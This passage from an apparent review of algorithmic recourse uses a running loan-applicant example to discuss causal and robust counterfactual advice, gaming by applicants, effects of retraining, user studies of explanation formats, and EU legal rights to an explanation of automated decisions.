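Trying other incomes shows that Ana needs 60 in her present job, where her debt would be 20 and her score 50. With a new employer she would need 80.

An income of 50 would still be enough if she kept her debt at 10 while earning more. But not borrowing more is also an action, and it may be a hard one. The usual distance measure doesn't count it because the debt entry doesn't change.

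Karimi and colleagues add that some actions replace a feature's usual causes while others only add to them. A greenhouse replaces the outdoor temperature, whereas someone who borrows from family to raise their bank balance will normally keep saving from their salary. They also distinguish features that nobody can change, such as race, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. They mention Ana's problem, where a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment, but leave such actions to later work.

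In a test on German credit data, the model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 as a risk. The nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, acting on counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than following the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Karimi and colleagues calculated effort from causal equations they had fitted to the data, so the figures show the possible gain if those equations are right.

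### When nobody knows the causal model

The equations are the weak point, because the true causal model is rarely known. Karimi and colleagues concede this, but they reply that ordinary counterfactual advice also assumes a causal model, one in which no feature affects any other, and that this model is usually wrong.

The reply is fair, but a more elaborate model can also be wrong. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that advice based on a mistaken causal model may require more effort than necessary or fail. If Ana's borrowing doesn't rise with her income, advice based on the equation above would have her earn 60 when 50 would be enough.

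The same paper proposes estimating the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. This requires knowing which features affect which, but not the exact equations, and the resulting advice is less precise. At an income of 70, a typical applicant owes 30, so someone with Ana's two years in the job would score 50. The advice for people like Ana would therefore be to earn 70, but Ana needs only 60 because she borrows less than most. Someone who borrows more than most would still be refused after following the same advice.

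Tampieri and colleagues propose questioning each applicant. This could make the advice more precise, but in simulations their system still had difficulty with complex, non-linear relationships.

A lender can establish some causal links without statistics, however. A new job resets the years in the job because of how the lender defines that feature. The lender can build such links into its advice even if it doesn't know how income affects borrowing.

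### Approval without better odds of repayment

Ana's brother could pay off her debt of 10 if she agrees to repay him instead. Her recorded debt would fall to 0, her score would rise to 50, and the lender would approve her. But she would still have the same repayments to make, so she would be no more likely to repay the new loan.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, use "gaming" for actions that improve the decision without improving the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Their example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid with a model that uses symptoms and vaccinations. Cough drops may get an infected visitor admitted, while vaccination lowers the risk of infection. A counterfactual explanation can recommend either, and so can the method of Karimi and colleagues, because it traces an action's effect on the model's decision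 rather than on the infection.

The improvement-focused method changes the condition that an action has to meet:

minimise cost(a), subject to P(good outcome after a, given the person's features) ≥ γ

For a lender, the good outcome is repayment, and γ is a target such as 95%. Only actions that change the causes of repayment can meet the target, so the search ignores features that are merely correlated with repayment.

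Approval then follows with a probability that can be calculated, as long as the model's predicted probabilities stay accurate after the change. Let t be the probability of repayment at which the lender approves, and η the chance that someone who follows the advice gets approval. The predicted probability is at most 1 for those approved and at most t for those refused, so the average, γ, can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

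η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 95% and t at 50%, the chance of approval is at least 90%.

König and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on four simulated datasets with known causal relationships, using 200 people in each of ten runs. The table gives the results for counterfactuals (CF) and for the improvement-focused method (ICR) with a target of 95%. "Improved" is the percentage of people who had the good outcome after following the advice. "Refit" is the percentage approved by other models trained on the same data. Each dataset has its own cost scale.

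| Data | Improved, CF | Improved, ICR | Refit, CF | Refit, ICR | Cost, CF | Cost, ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, causes only | 41 | 95 | 60 | 99 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Invented, one non-cause | 17 | 96 | 67 | 98 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Programmers' skill | 0 | 98 | 76 | 98 | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| Covid screening | 0 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The original models approved nearly everyone who followed either the counterfactuals or the improvement-focused advice. For the programmers, all the counterfactuals recommended improving a profile on GitHub, a code-sharing website, for instance by adding more contributions, but this made nobody a better programmer. The improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or gain experience, which required more than eight times as much effort.

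An applicant who only wants a favorable decision may reasonably prefer the easier route of gaming the model, and König and colleagues accept that this can be justified if the model is doing something morally questionable. With a loan, gaming is riskier for the applicant because she may end up with a debt she can't repay. The method's results assume correct causal knowledge and no hidden common causes. These conditions were guaranteed in the simulations, but a real lender would have to establish them.

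### How recourse can lower accuracy

A lender can make more mistakes even when applicants who follow the advice really do become more likely to repay. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a model's error rate with and without recourse. The nearest counterfactual takes a person to the decision boundary, where it is least certain whether they will repay.

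Take 100 refused applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying. The lender is wrong about the 10 who would have repaid. Now all 100 follow its advice, reach the boundary and get their loans:

- If the improvement is real, each now has the 50% chance of repaying that is typical at the boundary. About 50 default, so the lender's errors rise from 10 to 50.
- If only the entries in their applications changed, each still has a 10% chance. About 90 default.

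Fokkema and colleagues call these the compliant and defiant cases, and prove that the error rate rises in both whenever any refused people follow the advice. They assume that the model was the best possible one before anyone followed the advice, that it approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, that wrong refusals and defaults count equally, and that following the advice moves people exactly to the decision boundary. Errors also rose in a large majority of their experiments, on both simulated and real data.

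A lender usually loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer, so its cut-off is likely to be well above 50%, which changes the result. With a cut-off of 90%, refusing 100 people who have an 80% chance of repaying is a mistake in 80 cases. If they really improve to 90% and get their loans, only about 10 cases are mistakes. Error rates also leave out part of what matters to applicants. In the compliant example above, 50 people who would have been refused got a loan and repaid it, and another 50 defaulted.

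Advice can also be designed to move applicants beyond the decision boundary. If the 100 applicants each reached a 95% chance of repaying, the goal of the improvement-focused method, about 5 would default, fewer than the original 10 errors. Fokkema and colleagues point out that methods designed to produce realistic counterfactuals achieve this only by luck, since they check how common a combination of features is, not how often people with it repay.

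A lender that expects to give recourse may also adjust its model beforehand. In the defiant case, its best response is to cancel the effect of the advice, for instance with a stricter cut-off. The error rate is then the same as without recourse, and the applicants have made an effort without benefit. In the compliant case, a lender that plans ahead can reduce its errors, and only here does the paper find a clear benefit.

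### A year later

In a different year, Ana stays with her employer, gets a raise to 50 and reaches three years in the job. Her score is 50 − 10 + 15 = 55. But the lender has since raised its cut-off to 60, so it refuses her.

A lender that retrains its model on the same data can get a different one, because training involves some chance. The "Refit" columns above show that on three of the four datasets, equally good new models approved only 60% to 76% of the people who had followed a counterfactual. These people had changed just enough for the original model to approve them, and the new model's boundary lay in a slightly different place. On the fourth dataset, Covid, the new models approved 100%. Ahmed and colleagues note that robustness to this kind of variation needs a different test from robustness to new data, and a method that passes one test may fail the other.

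Advice that leaves no margin also fails when someone falls slightly short of it. If the lender had kept its cut-off at 50 and Ana had reached an income of 49 with two years in the job, she would have scored 49, one point too low. If people who aim for the exact boundary land slightly below it as often as slightly above, about half will be refused again.

Advice can also fail because the applicant's circumstances change, even if the model stays the same. Ana may work for a raise of 10, but if pay in her trade falls by 3 while she does so, she ends up at 47. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) used causal models to simulate how people's features would develop over 100 time steps in three public datasets, on incomes, re-arrests and loans. They added rising or falling trends and seasonal swings, then checked how often advice worked for people who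 completed it at different steps. On the loan data, counterfactual advice worked for 92% of people at step 50, 46% at step 60 and 13% at step 100. On the income data, it still worked for 88% at step 100.

The trends were artificial, so these percentages don't show how quickly real advice goes out of date. De Toni and colleagues explain that measuring this would take records of the same people applying repeatedly, which banks have but rarely share.

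Ana can't avoid the problem by asking for new advice at the end of the year. Following that advice would also take time, and the target could move again before she finished.

### Building in a margin

Robust recourse looks for an action that works in every scenario within a chosen set:

minimise cost(a), subject to approval after a in every scenario in the set

The scenarios may be different cut-offs, small errors in the person's data or imperfect execution of the action. An action that works in the worst scenario works in all of them, so the method is a form of worst-case optimisation.

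For Ana, who will have three years in the job and a debt of 10 by the time she applies again, the scenarios affect the income she should aim for:

| What the advice allows for | Income needed | Raise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 45 | 5 |
| The cut-off rises to as much as 60 | 55 | 15 |
| The same, and her income ends up to 3 short of the target | 58 | 18 |

The safest plan takes more than three times as much effort as the first. If the cut-off stays at 50 and Ana reaches her target, 13 of the 18 will have been unnecessary. If the cut-off rises to 65, even an income of 58 is too low. More generally, De Toni and colleagues prove that for any given fixed margin, some trend will make it too small.

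They therefore replace the margin with a forecast. Their method simulates what a person's features may be by the time the person acts, finds the simulated future in which the advice does worst, adjusts the advice for that future, and repeats. The table shows the percentage of advice that worked on the loan data. Of the two causal methods, both described earlier, one uses the person's own hidden circumstances and the other uses the average for similar people.

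| Method | Margin | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | small | 92 | 46 | 50 | 13 |
| Counterfactual | large | 91 | 54 | 57 | 17 |
| Causal, individual | small | 86 | 39 | 42 | 7 |
| Causal, individual | large | 92 | 65 | 66 | 24 |
| Causal, similar people | small | 92 | 54 | 54 | 15 |
| Causal, similar people | large | 78 | 60 | 61 | 39 |
| Forecast | from the data | 82 | 89 | 84 | 72 |

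A causal model of the features didn't protect people against the trend. A larger margin helped only partly, and on the income data it did harm, cutting the similar-people method's success rate at step 50 from 98% to 54%. The forecast did far better on the loan data, partly because it recommended changing income, the feature with the trend, which the other methods left out. But its 72% success rate at step 100 is an average over ten runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. On the re-arrest data, the forecast underestimated the trend, and by step 100 its success rate had dropped to 78%, below the 87% of the similar-people method with a small margin.

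A better forecast would help, but only partly. De Toni and colleagues prove that if the future involves any chance, nobody can calculate in advance the best action for a particular person.

### When many people take the same advice

Retraining also brings in data from people who have followed the lender's advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines how this can make the advice stop working. In the paper's example, a company's model has learned that good software engineers tend to have either a master's degree or a busy GitHub profile. The company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, and many install a tool that generates activity every day. Activity is then no longer a sign of skill, so the retrained model gives it no weight, and the applicants who followed the advice are rejected again.

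Ana's years in the job may be a sign of this kind, predicting repayment only because reliable people tend to keep their jobs. If so, applicants who stay on just to qualify for a loan will weaken the connection, and a lender that retrains its model would give fewer points for each year in the job.

Advice about real causes is safer, but it can fail too. In another of the paper's examples, a degree helps people to qualify, and so does a hidden quality, autonomy. The model accepts people with a degree because 55% of them are qualified and the cut-off is 50%. The people it rejects have no degree and mostly low autonomy, and if they take a degree, only 18% of them become qualified. Out of 1,000 applications, let 800 come from the original population and 200 from rejected people who have since taken a degree:

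- Of the original 800, 400 have a degree, and 220 of those are qualified.
- Of the 200 reapplicants, 36 are qualified.
- Of all 600 people with a degree, 256 are qualified, which is 43%.

The retrained model therefore rejects everyone with a degree, including the 400 who had one from the start and never asked for advice.

Advice to change only causes remains valid after retraining if the hidden influences change independently between applications, or if a person's features reveal as much about those influences after the action as before it. The second condition holds in simple models where the effects add up.

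The experiments covered five kinds of simulated data and a model of first-year college grades. In each, people who had acted on advice supplied a third of the data for retraining. On the college data, acceptance of those people fell by nearly 80% when they had followed counterfactuals or ordinary causal recourse. With improvement-focused advice, acceptance didn't fall in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made it easier to change a sign of success than a cause, so the fall of nearly 80% applies where gaming is easy.

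If places are limited, advice can affect other applicants even when the model isn't retrained. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) studies settings in which applicants compete, so a person can follow the advice and still lose to someone with a higher score. If Ana's lender had money for only three loans, it would give them to F, E and C, who scores 60. Suppose the lender tells both Ana and D that a score of 61 would be enough, and both reach it. Only one of them can have the third loan, and C no longer gets one, though C's application hasn't changed. The paper presents a system trained to give advice that allows for this competition and stays valid for a set period.

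Altmeyer concludes from simulations that minimising each person's own effort neglects the hidden burdens that recourse places on others. One remedy Altmeyer tests is to compute the advice using a more conservative cut-off, which requires more of each applicant in order to protect the rest.

### If the lender promised to honour its advice

A lender could take the risk off its applicants by guaranteeing its advice for a year. Ana, with an income of 50 and a score of 55, would then get her loan despite the new cut-off. If the lender had raised the cut-off because more borrowers were defaulting, it would bear the extra risk of default itself.

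The lender's obligation would depend heavily on how the promise was worded. If it covered the whole row in the counterfactual (an income of 50, a debt of 10 and two years in the job), Ana would have no claim if she had changed employer. If it covered income alone, the lender would have to approve her with a score of 40.

König and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that a decision-maker who guarantees advice that brings no improvement is committing to wrong decisions. An employer that honoured the counterfactuals in their programming data would have had to accept everyone who followed them, although none were qualified. A binding promise would therefore give lenders a strong reason to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely, but also a reason to demand a wide margin or offer less advice.

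An expiry date would limit the lender's commitment and show Ana how long she has. König and colleagues also suggest stating the probability of approval, for example that at least 90% of people in a described group who take a certain step will be approved. Ana would still carry some of the risk, but she could weigh it before resigning.

Neither measure increases the number of loans available. If the lender with money for three loans had promised one each to Ana and D, it could keep both promises only by refusing E as well as C.

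## Do people predict and act better with these explanations?

An explanation helps people only if they understand it, and researchers have seldom checked whether they do. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactuals included any test with users. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a survey of more than 100 methods that puts the figure at 21%.

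Existing tests measure different things. In some, people predict what a model will do with a new case. In others, people choose an action, and researchers check whether it gets a better decision. Other tests only record what people think of an explanation, which is easiest to measure, but people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

### Predicting a model from its anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken, or were taking, a machine learning course. The students had to predict the output of two models, one that predicted adults' incomes and one that predicted whether released prisoners would be re-arrested. For each model, they looked at ten predictions without explanations and then made their own predictions for ten new people. They made ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Every student got anchors for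 one model and LIME's weights for the other, so only about 13 students saw each type of explanation for a given model. The researchers told students to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two pictures. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of attempted predictions that were right.

| Task | Explanation | Accuracy | Attempted (%) | Seconds per answer |
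|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Income | one LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 |
| Income | one anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 |
| Income | two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 |
| Income | two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest | none | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| Re-arrest | one LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest | one anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest | two LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
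| Re-arrest | two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 |
| First picture | none | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 |
| First picture | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 |
| First picture | anchor | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | none | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 |
| Second picture | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 |
| Second picture | anchor | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 |

Students were at least 93% accurate with anchors in five of the six comparisons with LIME. Their accuracy was slightly higher with LIME in two of the six. They answered faster with anchors every time, and many said applying a rule was easier than combining weights.

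Students' high accuracy with anchors came partly from answering less often. With one anchor for the income model, they attempted 43% of the cases and got all of them right. With one LIME explanation, they attempted 89%, getting roughly 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong. LIME therefore led to more right answers, but also to many wrong ones that students felt very confident about. An auditor who will act on each prediction should prefer the anchor. LIME might have done better if students had been required to answer every time.

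Some of the figures are hard to interpret. For example, accuracy on re-arrest fell from 98.1% to 72.9% with a second LIME explanation, but with so few students this could be chance. The students also knew what a model and a prediction were, which a loan applicant may not.

A later test was less favourable. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors, on text and tabular data, and tried to isolate the effect of the explanation from other influences. It found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict models of tabular data, and the researchers' own method, based on typical examples, helped them predict the effect of altering a case. The study found no clear benefit from Anchors. The advantage in the 2018 study may therefore not carry over to other tasks and other people, though this doesn't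 prove that anchors are useless.

### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual gives Ana a single set of values, such as an income of 50 with everything else unchanged. Some newer methods give a range for every feature and guarantee approval for any combination inside the ranges. Ana's ranges could be an income of 50 to 70, a debt of 0 to 10 and two to four years in the job. The least favourable combination scores 50 − 10 + 10 = 50, so the lender approves all of them. With these ranges, she would also have hesitated to change employer, because zero years in the job lies outside them. The lender can still approve combinations outside the ranges, though, and a new job that paid 60 would be enough.

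VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared the two formats with 252 American adults, who played the part of refused loan applicants. The model was a random forest trained on public loan data, with four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the size of the loan and its term. Each participant saw either single values or ranges and answered four questions of each of these kinds:

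- Which of three changes is most likely to get this application approved?
- Will the model approve this new application?
- Which feature of an approved application is most likely to cause a refusal if it changes slightly?

People who saw ranges answered an average of 9.24 of the 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. Ranges were better for all three kinds of question.

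Participants' descriptions of how they answered suggest why. Of the 125 who saw single values, 45 judged an application by how close it was to those values. Closeness is unreliable because a nearby application can be on the wrong side of the decision boundary and a distant one on the right side. Only 14 of the 127 who saw ranges relied on closeness, and 59 checked whether the application fell inside the ranges.

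VanNostrand and colleagues also varied the presentation, using a table, sentences or a picture with number lines. The format made no clear difference to how much people understood, but people given the picture spent an average of 6 minutes on the questions, compared with more than 8 for those given sentences.

The explanation stayed on the screen during the questions, so people who were shown ranges could often read the answer from it. This is a fair test of whether an applicant can use an explanation, but she could pass it without learning anything about how the lender decides other cases.

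Röber and colleagues did test for that kind of learning. They asked 236 people, recruited online, to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw feature scores from SHAP, single-value counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described changes to a house that would lower its predicted price by €50,000. The experiment had three rounds:

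1. For 20 houses, people saw the model's prediction and their group's explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. They got the correct answers and the explanation afterwards.
3. For the last 30, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves.

In the first round, people who saw ranges made smaller errors than those who saw no explanation. In the third, they chose the model more often, although this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. No explanation helped in the second round, the only one that tested how well people could predict the model. People could apparently use ranges to interpret a prediction in front of them but didn't apply that knowledge to new houses.

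Even the first result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. Single values came close to a significant improvement over no explanation, with a p-value of 0.079 against the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Choosing the model more often usually helped people in this experiment, because they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a less accurate model. The researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so they couldn't see whether people shown ranges would also trust a bad model. An earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, described by VanNostrand and colleagues, gives reason to worry that they would. People who saw how much weight a model gave each feature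 predicted its behaviour more accurately but became worse at noticing its mistakes.

### Reading plots

None of these experiments included a partial dependence plot. The closest evidence comes from *FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for plotting how features interact around a single prediction. The participants in its study were all experienced in machine learning, and all but one knew partial dependence plots well. They quickly understood the display for one feature, but some needed help when it included more, and they found interaction effects the hardest to read. They also disagreed about what "uncertainty" meant on the plot. One participant thought it meant the model's uncertainty about its prediction.

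The study didn't test whether people read partial dependence plots correctly. It would be useful to show people the curve for the six applicants, ask what it implies for one of them, and count how many mistake the average for that applicant's prediction.

### Planning a second application

Ana needs to get a better decision for herself, which is a different task from predicting decisions about other people. Upadhyay and colleagues studied Ana's task with an invented case in which participants played career counsellors helping students whom a company had turned down for an internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and a course added one star to one skill. Participants could choose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters.

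A good plan got the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and risked eviction. Participants earned a small bonus for each plan that worked, and a larger one if the plan took less time.

The company's model added up the stars using weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the four skills. It knew nothing about the timetable or the rent. Every student needed at least three more stars, and seven combinations of courses would have been enough. Participants saw one of two explanations for each refusal:

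- a counterfactual, which showed the nearest CV that the model would have accepted
- reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order

Sometimes the timetable let the student finish the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. At other times those courses took three semesters, although a different plan would have taken two. The researchers included these scheduling conflicts to represent the many facts about a person's life that are missing from a model's data.

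Two further experiments tested whether other explanations worked better than reason codes. One used a bar chart that also showed how much each skill counted, and the other gave two counterfactuals instead of one. About 100 people took part in each experiment, excluding those who failed attention checks. The semester counts in the table are averages over successful plans only.

| Experiment | Explanation | Success (%) | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable clashes | Preferred by (%) |
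|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counterfactual | 78.5 | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74 |
| 1 | reason codes | 77.2 | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26 |
| 2 | bar chart | 81.0 | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76 |
| 2 | reason codes | 79.2 | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24 |
| 3 | two counterfactuals | 88.1 | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75 |
| 3 | reason codes | 72.3 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25 |

The researchers had expected the counterfactual to produce more acceptances in the first experiment because it states exactly what to change, but the difference in success was too small to be significant. The counterfactual led to slightly faster plans when the timetable fitted, but much slower ones when it clashed. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about nine in ten took three, compared with about half with reason codes.

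Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even when that meant a long wait. With reason codes, many noticed that the most important skill had no early course and chose more courses in the second most important skill. One participant said that reason codes felt "more like advice" and left more of a choice.

The bar chart contained more information than the list but didn't raise the success rate, and it made plans slightly slower when the timetable clashed. Some people saw how long the bar for the top skill was and waited for its courses.

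Two counterfactuals are harder to judge. They raised the success rate by almost 16 percentage points, whether or not the timetable fitted. When only one of the two fitted the timetable, people usually chose that one, and their successful plans took an average of 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. When neither fitted, most people followed one anyway and took three semesters. Upadhyay and colleagues treat speed when the advice clashes with the timetable as the most important measure, since real applicants nearly always have circumstances that the model doesn't take into account. But that measure leaves out every plan that failed. A student who can wait would do better with two counterfactuals, because a slow acceptance is better than a quick second refusal, though a student facing eviction might reasonably take the risk with reason codes.

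The experiments may also have made reason codes look more useful than they are in practice, because the list ranked the skills by the model's true weights and an extra star in any skill always helped. Lenders' lists can be much less useful. Cheon and colleagues checked lists produced with LIME and SHAP and found that most contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself.

Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their data were artificial and that none of the participants had been turned down for anything. They argue that the bad result for counterfactuals still matters because real life is more complicated than their timetable. That is a good argument that counterfactuals can mislead people, but the experiment can't show how often they do.

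Ana's second application followed the same pattern, failing after she changed employer to reach an income of 50. Reason codes comparing her with the average applicant would have listed income first and then years in the job. They would not have given her a target, but she would have learned from them that her years in the job mattered.

Experts may disregard counterfactuals. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study by Yacoby and colleagues in which judges received counterfactuals alongside risk assessments of people awaiting trial. The judges misinterpreted the counterfactuals at first and later ignored them, relying on their own knowledge.

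### Do people want the smallest change?

Most methods for computing counterfactuals look for the smallest change, on the assumption that people will find it most acceptable and easiest to carry out. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this on 362 workers in Japan who were interested in a car loan. The application was imaginary, but participants used their own details, so they were judging advice about their own lives.

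Participants filled in 16 features, including their position at work, years of service, English test score and use of LinkedIn. Two weeks later, each received a refusal and five plans for getting approval, ranging from one small change to changes to more than ten features. They rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. After removing plans that participants said were impossible for them, the researchers had 1,738 sets of ratings.

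The size of the change had no detectable effect on whether people accepted a plan as an explanation. Some participants found small changes unconvincing. One, whose plan was to get a university degree instead of a junior-college one, responded, "That's it?" Others found large changes persuasive because they saw them as a fair account of their own shortcomings. One participant gave the top rating to a plan that changed ten features, including a promotion from employee to company president, and remarked that "the career is too different".

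People were most willing to act on the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as the changes grew, until the plan was unrealistic and larger changes made little further difference. This supports searching for small changes, but it suggests that when only large changes can be found, choosing the smaller of two helps little.

The study's design creates a problem for its result on acceptance. The imaginary lender refused every loan above a quarter of the applicant's annual income, and all the participants had applied for a third of theirs. The researchers left income out of the 16 features because otherwise every plan would have included a pay rise. Each plan instead listed how the participant differed, apart from income, from a real person who earned enough to qualify. So none of the plans gave the real reason for the refusal, and participants who doubted that a little more teleworking would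 have changed the decision were right. People might accept a small change more readily if it addressed the real reason for a refusal.

This affects the ratings of willingness less, but they record what people said they would do. Participants did not have to take the actions they rated, such as working for years towards a promotion.

### What people like

In all three experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes. Those who liked counterfactuals said they were specific and made it easier to choose courses. Yet the same explanations led to the slowest plans when there were timetable clashes. Hase and Bansal likewise found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

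VanNostrand and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. People who said they understood the system better, and who answered more confidently, got more questions right. But the researchers analysed the two groups together, and ranges had raised both confidence and scores. Some of the link may therefore come from the difference between the groups, and it doesn't show that people who see a given explanation can tell how well they have understood it.

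An explanation can also be clear without being convincing. In the same study, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the model required the values it did. Some learned that they should ask for a larger loan to get approval, which they found illogical, and a few suspected that the lender was "predatory" or "sketchy". These participants wanted to know why the decision boundary was where it was, but a counterfactual only shows its location.

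Asking people is slow and expensive, so comparisons of counterfactual methods mostly rely on measures that a computer can calculate, such as the number of features changed. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these measures with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. The counterfactuals were for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels and predict heart disease. Participants judged whether each explanation was accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into one score.

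Across all the explanations, only one of the seven measures correlated significantly with this score, and the correlation was modest (0.31). That measure compares a counterfactual's distance from real cases with the new prediction to its distance from real cases with any other prediction. The other six measures, including the number of features changed and the distance from the original, had correlations below 0.1.

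The separate datasets show opposite patterns that are not visible in the overall figures. For mushrooms, several measures correlated negatively with the ratings, some as strongly as −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, reaching 0.52, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't, the preferences were the other way round. Either way, no measure correlated consistently with the ratings across the three datasets.

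Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations, using several kinds of model. Even the best kind was, on average, less accurate than always guessing the mean rating. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so it doesn't rule out weaker ones. But a measure can replace asking people for their opinions only if it is strongly related to those opinions.

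The pilot by Choudhury and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since people often preferred a counterfactual other than the nearest. A lender can therefore use a benchmark to learn which method changes the fewest features or stays closest to the applicant, but it has to ask its applicants which explanation they would prefer and see what happens when they reapply to learn which one works.

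## Which explanations meet the legal duty to give reasons?

European and American law both require lenders to give reasons, so lenders can't choose an explanation only by how well it helps applicants. American law requires a lender to state its main reasons for refusing credit, while European law more broadly requires an explanation of how an automated decision was made.

### The European right to an explanation

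The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A person who receives such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and can usually contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the specific decision made about them.

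The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

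The Court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data, and let her understand which of her personal data it used. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the duty. A company can't refuse to explain a decision because its model is complicated. If the score that led to the refusal differed from the one the agency disclosed, the agency had to explain the difference.

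The CJEU came close to describing a counterfactual in one paragraph of the ruling, where it wrote that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This permits such an explanation but does not require it, and leaves the national court to decide whether it is good enough in the particular case.

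People have a separate right to see the data. Ana could use that right to find a wrongly recorded debt without any explanation of the model.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling the customer more. An Austrian law supported this argument by denying access, as a general rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

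An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the customer to receive far more, including the formula, her score on each factor, and a list of scores the agency had calculated in the same way over a year. With that list, she could have checked whether the agency was telling the truth. The CJEU didn't make these disclosures a minimum requirement, so a person in her position may have to rely on an authority or a court to check.

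### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

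Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, decide on school admissions or set prices for life and health insurance. A lender's model is covered only if it counts as an AI system, and a formula written by hand might not.

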